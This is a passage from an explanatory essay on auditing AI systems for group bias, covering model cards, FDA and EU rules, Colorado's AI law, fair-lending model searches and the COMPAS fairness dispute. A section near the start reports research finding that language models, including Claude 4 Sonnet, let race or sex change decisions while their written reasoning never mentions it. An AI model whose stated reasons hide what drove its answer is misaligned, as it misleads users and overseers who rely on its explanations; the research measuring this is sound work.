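This is nearly the reverse of the hiring result, where instructions failed and the internal edit worked. The methods differed. Karvonen and Marks shifted a whole direction in every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace mainly switched off individual features in one layer. The tasks also differed. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in real clinical notes, race may be spread across many features and mixed up with medical concepts. If so, removing all of it could also remove information the model needs for the diagnosis. A developer who edits a model this way still has to test its outputs on the task it will perform.

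### The reasons a model gives

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit something that influenced the answer. In the belligerence test, Ahsan and Wallace changed the model's answers by turning up the race feature, then searched its reasoning for words related to race and found none. For one patient, the answer changed from "no" to "yes", and the model gave stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication as its reasons.

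Karvonen and Marks found the same in hiring. Asking for reasoning removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of applicants. They searched the explanations for mentions of race or sex and had another model review them, but found none. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason step by step and favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points in that test. Changing only the applicant's apparent race or sex had reversed the decision for 63 CVs, and the written reasoning did not mention either in any of those cases.

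## The case for publishing how a model was tested

British officials knew for over a year that the police's face search software was biased, but the public did not, and even the data protection regulator learned of it late. Supporters of disclosure see this as proof that finding bias is not enough, because hospitals, doctors, patients and suspects can't respond to a fault they haven't been told about.

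Supporters of publication also argue that keeping test methods secret weakens the incentive to test. If a hospital can't tell a carefully tested sepsis model from a carelessly tested one, it will probably choose on price and overall accuracy. A developer that spent months checking results for 15 attributes then earns nothing for the effort.

### How disclosure could prevent harm

Having to publish test results could change what developers do before anyone reads the document. A developer who must report sensitivity for each racial group has to measure it, and may fix an embarrassing gap before release. This works only if developers can't leave the entry blank or choose flattering groups, so someone has to set the required contents and check them. Governments have tried to impose such duties. Examples are New York City's law on audits of hiring tools and a 2024 US rule on model cards for health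 software, which the federal government repealed in 2026.

Buyers could use published test results to refuse a model, or to limit it to the groups and uses for which it works. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, argues that health system leaders have the most direct leverage because they decide which tools to buy, deploy and monitor. Runquist offers them sample contract clauses and an equity checklist to complete before a purchase. To use test results this way, a hospital needs them before it signs a contract, in a form it can compare across products, and from patients who resemble its own. It also needs an alternative, which may not exist if its medical record software comes with only one sepsis model.

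To check a developer's claims, researchers, journalists and regulators would need to know the version of the model, the threshold, how the developer defined the label, and the counts behind each percentage. To repeat the test, they would also need access to the model and suitable cases. NPL's report on the police software named the version and gave results at several thresholds. Cognitec replied that later versions were less biased, a claim that others could test.

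Published results could also help people harmed by a model seek compensation or challenge a decision. They would first have to find out that a model was involved, and would then need a law that treats the harm as a wrong, an organisation to hold responsible, and evidence that the model's error contributed to the harm. A hospital that had read about a model's poor results for a group would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem. But a high error rate for a group can't prove that the model caused one patient's missed diagnosis. The prospect of lawsuits may also make companies reluctant to measure differences between groups that they would have to disclose, so a duty to publish works better alongside a duty to test.

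### What the documents contain

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Their template has nine parts:

- details of the model, including its version
- intended use
- the groups, instruments and conditions that might affect performance
- the measures and thresholds used
- the test data
- the training data
- results, for each group and for combinations of groups
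- ethical considerations
- warnings and recommendations.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a smile detector. The card shows that when the detector reported a smile on an older man's face, it was wrong much more often than for other groups.

A card describes one model, but developers may train many models on the same data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed a separate document for each dataset. It explains why and how the data were collected, what they contain, how they were cleaned and labelled, what uses are suitable and who maintains them. This information can expose problems that results by group miss. For example, a note that the label was total spending could have alerted buyers to the flaw in the health model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

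The STANDING Together recommendations apply this idea to health data. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to them, and Alderman, Palmer and colleagues published the final version in 2024. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 cover how to document a dataset and 11 cover how to use one. The people who compile a dataset should describe who is in it, who is missing, how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity, and any known sources of bias. Developers who use it should identify in advance the groups at risk of harm, then report how the model performs for them. This split makes sense because a developer often can't find out how a hospital recorded ethnicity ten years ago.

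### A sepsis model's entry for a small group

Suppose a developer tests a sepsis model on 12,000 hospital admissions, and one ethnic group accounts for 800 of them, including 40 with sepsis. The model card could report the test results with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | This group | All other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 800 | 11,200 |
| True cases | 40 | 560 |
| True cases that the model caught | 28 | 448 |
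| Sensitivity | 70% (55–82%) | 80% (76–83%) |
| False positive rate | 10% (8–12%) | 10% (9–11%) |
| Precision | 27% (19–36%) | 30% (27–32%) |
| Average predicted risk | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Observed frequency of sepsis | 5.0% (3.7–6.7%) | 5.0% (4.6–5.4%) |

Sensitivity is ten percentage points lower for the group, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from 2 points higher to 26 points lower. If the model had caught four more of the 40 patients, there would have been no gap. A card that reported only "no statistically significant difference" would be accurate, but it could reassure a buyer about a model that may miss nearly half of the group's cases.

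The card should therefore state how large a gap the test could have found. Roy and colleagues' formula gives 29 points, but it treats both groups as having 40 true cases. With 560 in the comparison group, a better estimate is

2.8 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 560) ≈ 0.21

or 21 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of ten points, the developer would need about 210 true cases from the group, five times as many as it has.

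The average predicted risk of 4.2% lies within the interval for the observed frequency, so there is no clear sign of poor calibration overall. These averages can't show whether the model is calibrated at each level of risk, and dividing the scores into ten bands would leave an average of only four true cases in each.

The entry also needs a few sentences for readers who won't work through the table:

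> The model missed 12 of 40 sepsis cases in this group. Its true miss rate could be from about 18% to 45%, and this test is too small to show that the model works as well for this group as for others. Staff should not delay tests or treatment because of a low score. Hospitals with more cases from this group should check the model on their own records before relying on it.

The card should also give the model's version, the threshold, the definition of sepsis, how far ahead the model was predicting, and how many patients had no recorded ethnicity. If ethnicity was missing for 3,000 admissions, for example, the 40 known cases might not represent the whole group.

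### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that want to sell AI-enabled medical devices in the US. It recommends reporting performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, location and the equipment that collected the data. All estimates should have confidence intervals. If a device can run at several thresholds, the company should give results by group at each one where applicable, which would make it harder to publish only the results for the threshold that looks fairest. A company without demographic data should explain why, and how it has controlled the resulting risk.

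The draft is less strict about the number of patients from each group. A company needs a statistically adequate sample from a group only if it makes a specific claim about how the device performs in that group. Otherwise, it should try to include a "reasonable" number. The result for a group can then be very imprecise. In the FDA's fictional example, a heart test has a sensitivity of 83.6% for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who make up 0.3% of a sample of 25,000. If the disease is as common among them as in the whole sample, the group has only about 15 true cases. If the test caught 13 of 15, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 62% to 96%. The example has placeholders for the intervals, which the FDA tells companies to fill in.

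Much of this information would go to the device's users in its labelling. The FDA also publishes a summary for most devices it authorises. Its recommended contents for the summary include the demographic make-up of the training and test data but not results by group. The sample summary does include them, in tables before the model card. The card gives only overall results and a warning that just 10% of participants were under 40. A buyer who read only the card would not learn that sensitivity was 85.3% for White patients and 82.9% for Black patients.

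The agency also warns that telling users about a serious risk, including worse performance in some groups, "alone may not be an adequate risk control". A nurse checking a sepsis score during a night shift is unlikely to open the manual. The agency recommends that companies put important information where people need it, such as on the screen or in an alert, and check that users understand it.

The draft is not binding, and the final version will not be either. It was still unfinished in October 2026, as Taylor reports.

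Generative models, which produce text, images or other content, are harder to describe in a short card. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asking for comments on how to evaluate devices that use them. The paper is not guidance and sets no requirements. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA suggests ten types of test, including one that compares performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels. Dialect, accent and literacy are useful additions to race, sex and age, because a medical chatbot could fail a patient who describes chest pain in an unfamiliar dialect.

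Many such devices run on a general-purpose model from another company. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device maker would have to evaluate the finished product and could not rely on tests of the underlying model alone. But the device maker may know little about that model, so the FDA is considering a voluntary file that the model's developer could submit, perhaps as a model card.

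Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists subgroup performance, known limitations, the origin of the training data and commitments about updates among the possible contents of a file that a model's developer could give the FDA. The FDA would keep the file confidential, and device makers could refer to it with the developer's permission without necessarily seeing it. Such a file might lead developers to test more, and it would help the FDA's reviewers. It would do little for hospitals, independent researchers or patients, who would still not see the results.

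Final rules could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed only several years later.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take steps to detect, prevent and correct these biases. Under Article 13, a system's instructions must, where appropriate, describe how it performs for the groups on which the buyer will use it. These instructions go to the organisation using the system, so the Act does more to inform buyers than to support public scrutiny.

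A developer can't measure results by ethnicity without knowing people's ethnicity, which European privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems. Legislators reasoned that bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system, and that systems not classed as high-risk can also shut people out of public services.

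The permission applies only where such processing is strictly necessary. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the main safeguards require an organisation to consider first whether synthetic or less sensitive data would be enough, and to replace names with codes, control access, limit sharing and delete the data promptly. A company outside the high-risk class may now test for bias this way, but Orrick points out that the amendment creates no duty to look for bias.

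The same amendment delayed the high-risk duties. For stand-alone systems in certain areas, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says these areas include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. This later date would apply to a sepsis model that qualifies as high-risk. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

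According to Orrick, a stand-alone system already on the market by December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore sell a hiring model in November 2027 and leave it largely unchanged for years without meeting the high-risk duties. The permission to use sensitive data already applies, so developers can start testing now.

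### What companies publish

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public records of 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. The records described clinical performance studies for 505 of them. Of those, 145 (28.7%) had data by sex and 117 (23.2%) addressed age groups, which is 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. The share with results by group may be lower, because data by sex can mean only the number of men and women who took part.

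Race is reported even less often. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) found that only 3.6% of 692 devices authorised up to 2023 had public records giving the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. For 99.1%, the records contained no socioeconomic information. Companies may have given the FDA more information than it published, but a hospital could not use the unpublished information to compare products. Both reviews cover devices authorised before the draft guidance of January 2025, so they can't show whether it has improved reporting.

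Voluntary model cards have similar gaps. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. The limitations and evaluation sections, which a buyer worried about bias would need most, were among those they left out most often.

The leading AI laboratories publish much longer documents, called system cards, when they release a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, covers bias mainly through a test of political even-handedness and a benchmark called BBQ. OpenAI also used BBQ in its 2025 card for GPT-5. BBQ's questions, like those Mozo Quesada and colleagues used, invite a stereotyped answer. Refusals and the order of the answer options can distort the results, so a low bias score is more convincing if the laboratory also states whether it tried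 different orders and how often the model declined to answer.

Even a well-run BBQ test provides little evidence about whether a model gives worse medical advice to poor patients or favours job applicants from some groups. Laboratories can't test every product that other companies build on their models, so those companies have to publish their own test results.

### Trade secrets, privacy and small groups

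Companies' concern about trade secrets is a weak reason to withhold results by group, because a competitor who learns that a model has a sensitivity of 70% learns almost nothing about how to build it. It is a stronger reason to withhold the sources of training data or the details of a model's design. The FDA lets companies leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of public summaries, which seems a reasonable compromise as long as they can't classify a high error rate as confidential.

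The competitive problem is harder to solve. A company that admits to a ten-point gap may lose sales to a rival with a larger gap that it never measured. According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics, which advises device makers, thinks openness could help a model developer stand out, because device makers would find it easier to get their products authorised. The FDA also cites evidence that appropriate information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. But people who are willing to use a device won't necessarily use it safely, and neither incentive gives a developer much reason to publish bad results. Requiring every competitor to publish the same figures would remove the advantage of staying silent.

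Privacy concerns begin before publication, because somebody has to collect and store information about race, health or sexual orientation. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked that bias tests continue to use such data only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. But without this data, no one can measure whether the model works worse for groups defined by these traits.

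Publishing small numbers can also reveal patients' identities. If a card for one hospital shows that both sepsis patients from a small ethnic community died, local readers might identify them. Hiding that row may not help if the card still gives the total and every other group's figures, because a reader can subtract to find the missing number. The agency that runs Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, bars the publication of patient counts from 1 to 10 taken from its data. Under such a rule, the Stanford team could not have published its finding that Epic's model flagged only 2 of 22 patients in one group. Combining results from several hospitals protects patients better and still reports the group separately, whereas merging the group into "Other" can hide the people the model serves worst.

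Figures for small groups are also unreliable, but leaving them out doesn't make the model any safer, and publishing the counts lets others add to them. Six hospitals with 40 true cases each would together have 240, enough to look for the ten-point gap that the sepsis developer could not reliably detect. The hospitals would all need to use the same model version, threshold and definition of sepsis, which is another reason to include those details on the card.

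## The case against relying on group audits

Some critics, for opposite reasons, think that a group audit is the wrong main safeguard, even if the auditor is careful and the company publishes everything. Researchers concerned about who controls these systems think that audits don't go far enough, because auditors take the system's purpose for granted. The US federal government and the AI company xAI object to laws that make companies prevent unequal results, arguing that a gap between groups does not prove that anyone suffered discrimination.

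### Audits that leave the purpose alone

An audit usually starts after someone has decided what the model should predict, and that decision can itself introduce bias. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer who wants software to find good employees and defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, the software will put them at a disadvantage, even if they do the rest of the job better. An auditor could confirm that the model predicts lateness equally well for every group without asking whether punctuality was the right thing to measure.

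Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe a risk they call "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, and its engineers turn that choice into a technical target. An auditor then checks the model against the target, which gives the original choice an audit's authority in the eyes of the public, even if nobody intended this. Their main example is the health model that predicted cost instead of illness, but they also argue that a statistically balanced system can serve a punitive welfare policy or surveillance that nobody should have automated.

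Auditors may also lack independence. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, an essay on the blog of ICLR, a machine learning conference, points out that the company using the system typically hires the auditor. There are dozens of fairness measures, some of which conflict, and such an auditor has a reason to pick the ones the company will pass. Audits also rarely give anyone the power to force a fix. The company can acknowledge a gap, call it unavoidable and carry on, then show the audit to a court or regulator as proof of diligence, which would make the system harder to challenge.

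The "power test" that Ragnedda and Ruiu propose would add four questions to an audit.

| Question | What the audit would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Who defined the problem? | Who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, why the label represents the real goal, and what would happen without automation |
| Who controls the system? | Who owns the data, model and computing infrastructure, and whether the institution could change supplier or shut the system down |
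| Who benefits, and who bears the errors? | Error rates by group, and any costs that the system moves onto others, such as the time that patients or applicants spend on appeals |
| Who can contest a decision? | Whether people can get information, correct their data, reach a responsible human and obtain a timely remedy |

Ragnedda and Ruiu would add these questions to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews instead of creating a new regulator. UNESCO's ethical impact assessment already covers whether adopting AI is justified at all. The EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights, but only encourages them to involve the people affected, "where appropriate".

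ICLR Blogposts goes further and calls for affected communities to have the power to refuse a system. It also suggests a simpler rule that nobody may deploy a system without a written justification if one group's false positive rate is more than 20% higher than other groups'. Approval would cover only a particular use, and could depend on quarterly audits and a working appeals process. The 20% rule would be easy to apply, but it is a ratio, so rates of 5% and 6.1% would be enough to require a justification. In a small group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

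The best reply is that a limited check still finds faults. Obermeyer and colleagues compared groups on illness as well as cost, which showed that the health model had the wrong objective. Asking "who defined the problem?" might have prompted that comparison, but the developer could also have given a plausible defence of using cost. The power test dates from August 2026, so there is no record yet of which faults it finds.

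These critics object to treating a passed audit as permission to deploy a model, but they do not want to abolish audits. Ragnedda and Ruiu call the existing mechanisms necessary, and ICLR Blogposts calls audits incomplete but not useless. The British police case, in which officials already knew about the bias, supports their objection.

### Unequal results without discrimination

Critics of relying on group audits point out that base rates can differ between groups. In the earlier hospital example, a model that never made a mistake would flag 30% of one group and 10% of the other. Gaps like this can come from differences in health, schooling or income that the model's owner did not cause. On this view, discrimination means treating a person differently because of race or sex, so a lender that applies the same rule to every applicant does not discriminate, even if the results differ between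 groups.

A law that penalises unequal totals could produce the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. The lender's safest course would be to track applicants' race and adjust its decisions until the totals looked acceptable. One way to do this openly is to set a separate threshold for each group, which narrowed the error gap in every one of Roy and colleagues' simulated runs. Two people with the same score can then get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

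The federal government has acted on this view since 2025. US law had long allowed disparate-impact claims against lenders, which do not require proof that anyone intended to discriminate. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator of lenders, wrote in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence". This essentially ended its reviews of potential disparate impact. An executive order followed in April 2025, suggesting that disparate-impact liability "violates our Constitution". The CFPB later removed this liability from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The removal does not settle what the Act itself prohibits, and courts have consistently found that the Act covers disparate impact.

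### Colorado's law

The dispute extended to AI regulation in Colorado, where a 2024 state law required organisations that build or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take steps against "algorithmic discrimination". According to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*, the law imposed a duty of reasonable care and required risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

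xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. It was the department's first intervention against a state's AI rules, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports. The federal complaint, which Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes, argues that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes "effectively requires" companies to use race, sex and religion when they build models. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) also objected that the law exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. One of its officials said that such laws "force AI models to produce false results".

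The exemption is a separate problem from the duty to prevent unequal outcomes, because a state could drop either one and keep the other. The complaint's prediction about race is easier to test, since US lenders have worked under disparate-impact rules for decades. Many responded by keeping race data away from the people who build the models. Whether the results would be false depends on how a company narrows the gap in outcomes.

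Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The legislature then replaced it, and the governor signed the new act on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). A federal proposal two months later still singled out the repealed law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

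In early December 2026, Colorado is therefore between two laws. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and contains no duty to test for bias. Developers must tell the organisations that use their systems about intended uses, training data and known limitations. Those organisations must tell people that software will influence a decision and, within 30 days of an unfavourable one, explain the software's part in it. The person can then correct factual errors in the data and ask for a review by someone with authority to change the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable".

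These rights partly answer the power test's question about who can contest a decision, but they help less against bias between groups. A rejected applicant can correct a wrong income figure but not the score, because the act excludes predictions and scores from correction. She also cannot tell from her own file that the model rejects people like her more often. Most of the duties also do not apply to medical devices that the FDA oversees, or to health care organisations under the federal health privacy law, except mainly when those organisations act as employers. The duties would usually not cover a hospital's sepsis model.

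The act still gives companies a reason to test, because developers and users remain liable under Colorado's existing discrimination law, each according to its share of the fault. The act also generally voids contract terms that shift this liability from one to the other. But only the attorney general can enforce the new duties and, until 2030, must usually first give a company 60 days to fix a violation.

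The details were still unsettled in the autumn. The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January, and the state held a hearing on an interim draft on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

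### Choosing among nearly equal models

The most developed answer to the objection that group audits lead to worse predictions comes from lending. If a model produces a large gap between groups, the lender searches for a "less discriminatory alternative", a model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap. As Black and colleagues explain, disparate-impact law does not require equal results, and a lender may keep a model with a gap if it meets "a legitimate business need". But that need is hard to claim when another model would reduce the gap with almost no loss of accuracy.

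Such alternatives exist because accuracy is an average, and many different sets of mistakes produce the same average. Two models that each misjudge 1,000 of 10,000 applicants could disagree about as many as 2,000 people. Often, several models fit the training data about equally well. Income, savings and payment history carry overlapping information, so a learning program can rely more on one or another with little loss of accuracy. These features may be distributed differently across groups, so the choice between them can change who gets a loan.

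A small group also has little effect on the average. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, an increase of ten percentage points in its error rate raises the overall error rate by only half a point. The Boston admissions experiment produced two models with the same overall accuracy whose sensitivity for Black patients differed by ten points.

In this invented example, a lender has 10,000 applicants and enough money for 7,000 loans. In group A, 85% of the 8,000 applicants would repay, and in group B, 80% of the 2,000 would. The lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default. For simplicity, it also knows whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Its developers train many models, including these four.

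| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 75% | 73% | 72% | 70% |
| Approved in group B | 50% | 58% | 62% | 70% |
| Group B's approval rate divided by group A's | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Defaults among the 7,000 loans | 520 | 522 | 530 | 570 |
| Correct decisions | 75.60% | 75.56% | 75.40% | 74.60% |
| Profit | $3.36 million | $3.35 million | $3.29 million | $3.01 million |

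Model 2 approves 160 more people in group B than Model 1 and makes four more wrong decisions in 10,000. That difference in accuracy is so small that another test set could easily reverse it. A lender that insisted on Model 1 because it was the most accurate would accept a much larger gap for no reliable benefit. Model 3 narrows the gap further and costs about 2% of the profit, while Model 4 removes it and costs about 10%.

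None of these models requires an applicant's group as an input. The lender uses that information only to compare finished models, then applies one rule to everyone. This answers much, but not all, of the complaint about treating individuals by group. The number of loans is fixed, so the 160 extra approvals in group B mean 160 fewer in group A, and the lender chose Model 2 partly because of that shift. Supporters can reply that nobody has a right to benefit from the particular mistakes of Model 1, which is no better at predicting who will repay. Opponents who think race should play no part in any choice, including the choice between models, will not accept this.

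### When accuracy has to be given up

Suppose the lender knew every applicant's true risk of default. It would have the fewest defaults if it lent to the 7,000 people with the lowest risk. To narrow the gap from there, it would have to replace someone in group A just inside the cutoff with someone in group B just outside it. On average, each swap adds

extra defaults = r_B − r_A

where r_B is the risk of the person who gains a loan and r_A the risk of the person who loses one. If the cutoff is 15%, swapping a person at 14.9% for one at 15.1% adds 0.002 defaults. Swapping a person at 5% for one at 30% adds 0.25. The first swaps are almost free, and the cost rises as the lender moves away from the cutoff. The invented models follow the same pattern: going from Model 1 to Model 2 moves 160 loans and adds 2 defaults, whereas going from Model 3 to Model 4 moves another 160 and adds 40.

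A lender that has run out of nearly equally accurate models therefore has to give up accuracy to narrow the gap further. Equal approval rates can require this even when the model is perfect. If the lender had money for only 7,000 loans, a perfect model could approve 70% of each group without any defaults. But if the lender could afford a loan for everyone who would repay, the model would approve 85% of group A and 80% of group B. To equalise those rates, the lender would have to refuse 400 people in group A who would repay, lend to 100 people in group B who would not, or do some of each. The federal critics are right that someone loses as a result, and lenders and legislators who want equal rates should say who that will be.

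The loss of accuracy can be smaller than it looks. Better information, such as rent payments for people with little credit history, could improve predictions and narrow the gap at the same time. The loss also matters less if the label was wrong, as it was in the health model that predicted cost.

### How lenders search in practice

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders check models for bias. Every interviewee from an institution covered by fair lending law described a unit responsible for compliance. Lenders typically sort models by risk and check whether any input is a protected attribute or a close stand-in for one. They also test the riskiest models, such as those that decide who gets a loan, for differences in results between groups. Except for mortgages, lenders generally have no record of a borrower's race, so they estimate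 it from surname and address.

Searches for alternative models vary greatly. Most interviewees described "drop-one" analysis, in which the team removes one input, retrains the model and checks whether the gap shrinks. This covers only a few of the possible models, and one engineer said it no longer works. A few lenders instead train thousands of candidates and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1–2% of the best. In the invented example, that tolerance would allow at least Models 2 and 3.

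Other lenders would reject both. A former regulator described several companies as "0 change", meaning that they accepted no loss of performance. One vendor had heard modellers argue that a difference of 0.000001 in ranking accuracy was meaningful. Another vendor pointed out that the same companies let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. That is a good question, but small losses of accuracy can cost real money, as the profits in the table suggest.

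Fear of using race illegally also makes the searches less effective. Many lenders separate the people who build a model from those who test it for bias, and only the testers see data on race. One engineer said builders were told to change a model but were not allowed to see the analysis showing what was wrong. Another lender gives its builders an automatic bias estimate but limits how often they can use it, in case repeated use, such as 150 attempts, indirectly reveals the demographic data. Black and colleagues think the law permits more than these lenders assume. As a compromise, some firms use group data only to compare models after training.

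The business side makes the final decision, and an executive can decide that a fairer model is not worth the cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. One lawyer's firm often did not run statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident that it could justify those models. Other interviewees described searches done mainly to produce paperwork for a regulator. This is close to what critics mean by theatre, and the industry has far more experience with such tests than most.

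Still, the rules produced work that would otherwise not have happened. One lawyer said the institution would not even do the review without the legal risk. The strongest pressure came from examiners, who can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint. Private lawsuits created much less pressure. Lenders concentrated their tests on race and sex, although the law covers other attributes, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

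The interviews cannot show how much these programmes narrowed the gaps in lending. They included nobody from smaller institutions, and interviewees may have described their own compliance work too favourably. The interviews also took place before the CFPB removed disparate-impact liability from its regulation. If lenders searched for fairer models mainly because of examiners, many may now search less, even though the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has not changed.

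## Which kind of equality should an audit require?

Supporters and critics of group audits disagree first about which figures should be equal across groups. The same model can pass one reasonable rule and fail another, and further testing won't resolve the conflict if the groups' base rates differ. The argument began with COMPAS, the tool that US courts use to predict new arrests.

### The COMPAS dispute

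COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 with whether police arrested the defendants again within two years. It counts a score of 5 or more as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
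| Flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Sensitivity | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased, because Black defendants with no new arrest were almost twice as likely as White ones to have been flagged. The vendor, Northpointe, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, as the precision figures show. ProPublica replied that equal reliability serves the judges who use the scores, but looks very different to defendants, particularly those whom the tool wrongly flags.

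*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters assembled their data, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes precision but has little effect on the false positive rates, so it does not explain the dispute.

### Why the measures conflict

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The model catches sensitivity × p × N true cases. For each of these, it also raises (1 − precision) / precision false alarms. At a precision of 60%, for example, there are two false alarms for every three true cases. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N people without the condition gives

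false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × sensitivity

In the earlier hospital example, both groups had a precision of 60% and a sensitivity of 70%, but their base rates were 30% and 10%:

- group A: (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.7 = 20%
- group B: (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.7 = 5.2%

An auditor who wants equal false positive rates from this model has to accept a gap somewhere else.

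| | Sensitivity (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Precision (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70%, 70% | 20%, 5.2% | 60%, 60% |
| Equal false positive rate and precision | 18%, 70% | 5.2%, 5.2% | 60%, 60% |
| Equal false positive rate and sensitivity | 70%, 70% | 20%, 20% | 60%, 28% |

Keeping precision equal would mean catching 65 of the 360 sick patients in group A, instead of 252. Keeping sensitivity equal would mean 216 false alarms in group B instead of 56, and most flags in that group would be wrong.

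Different base rates also account for most of the COMPAS gap. If both groups had the precision (61.4%) and sensitivity (62.6%) that ProPublica found for all defendants together, the formula would still give false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to prove the general result. If two groups have different base rates and a model has the same precision for both, it cannot also have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate for both groups unless it raises no false alarms.

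Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone picks a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- scores are calibrated within each group
- true cases have the same average score in each group
- people who are not true cases have the same average score in each group.

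A model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A little algebra shows why. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of true cases and y the average score of everyone else. Then

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, or equivalently y = p × (1 − x + y)

If x and y are the same for both groups but p differs, both sides of the second equation must be zero. Then y = 0 and x = 1, so every true case scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

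Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the groups' base rates are close to equal. The result holds for any way of assigning risk scores, including human judgement. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score is enough to meet the conditions, so meeting them does not make a model useful.

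### When a good model produces a gap

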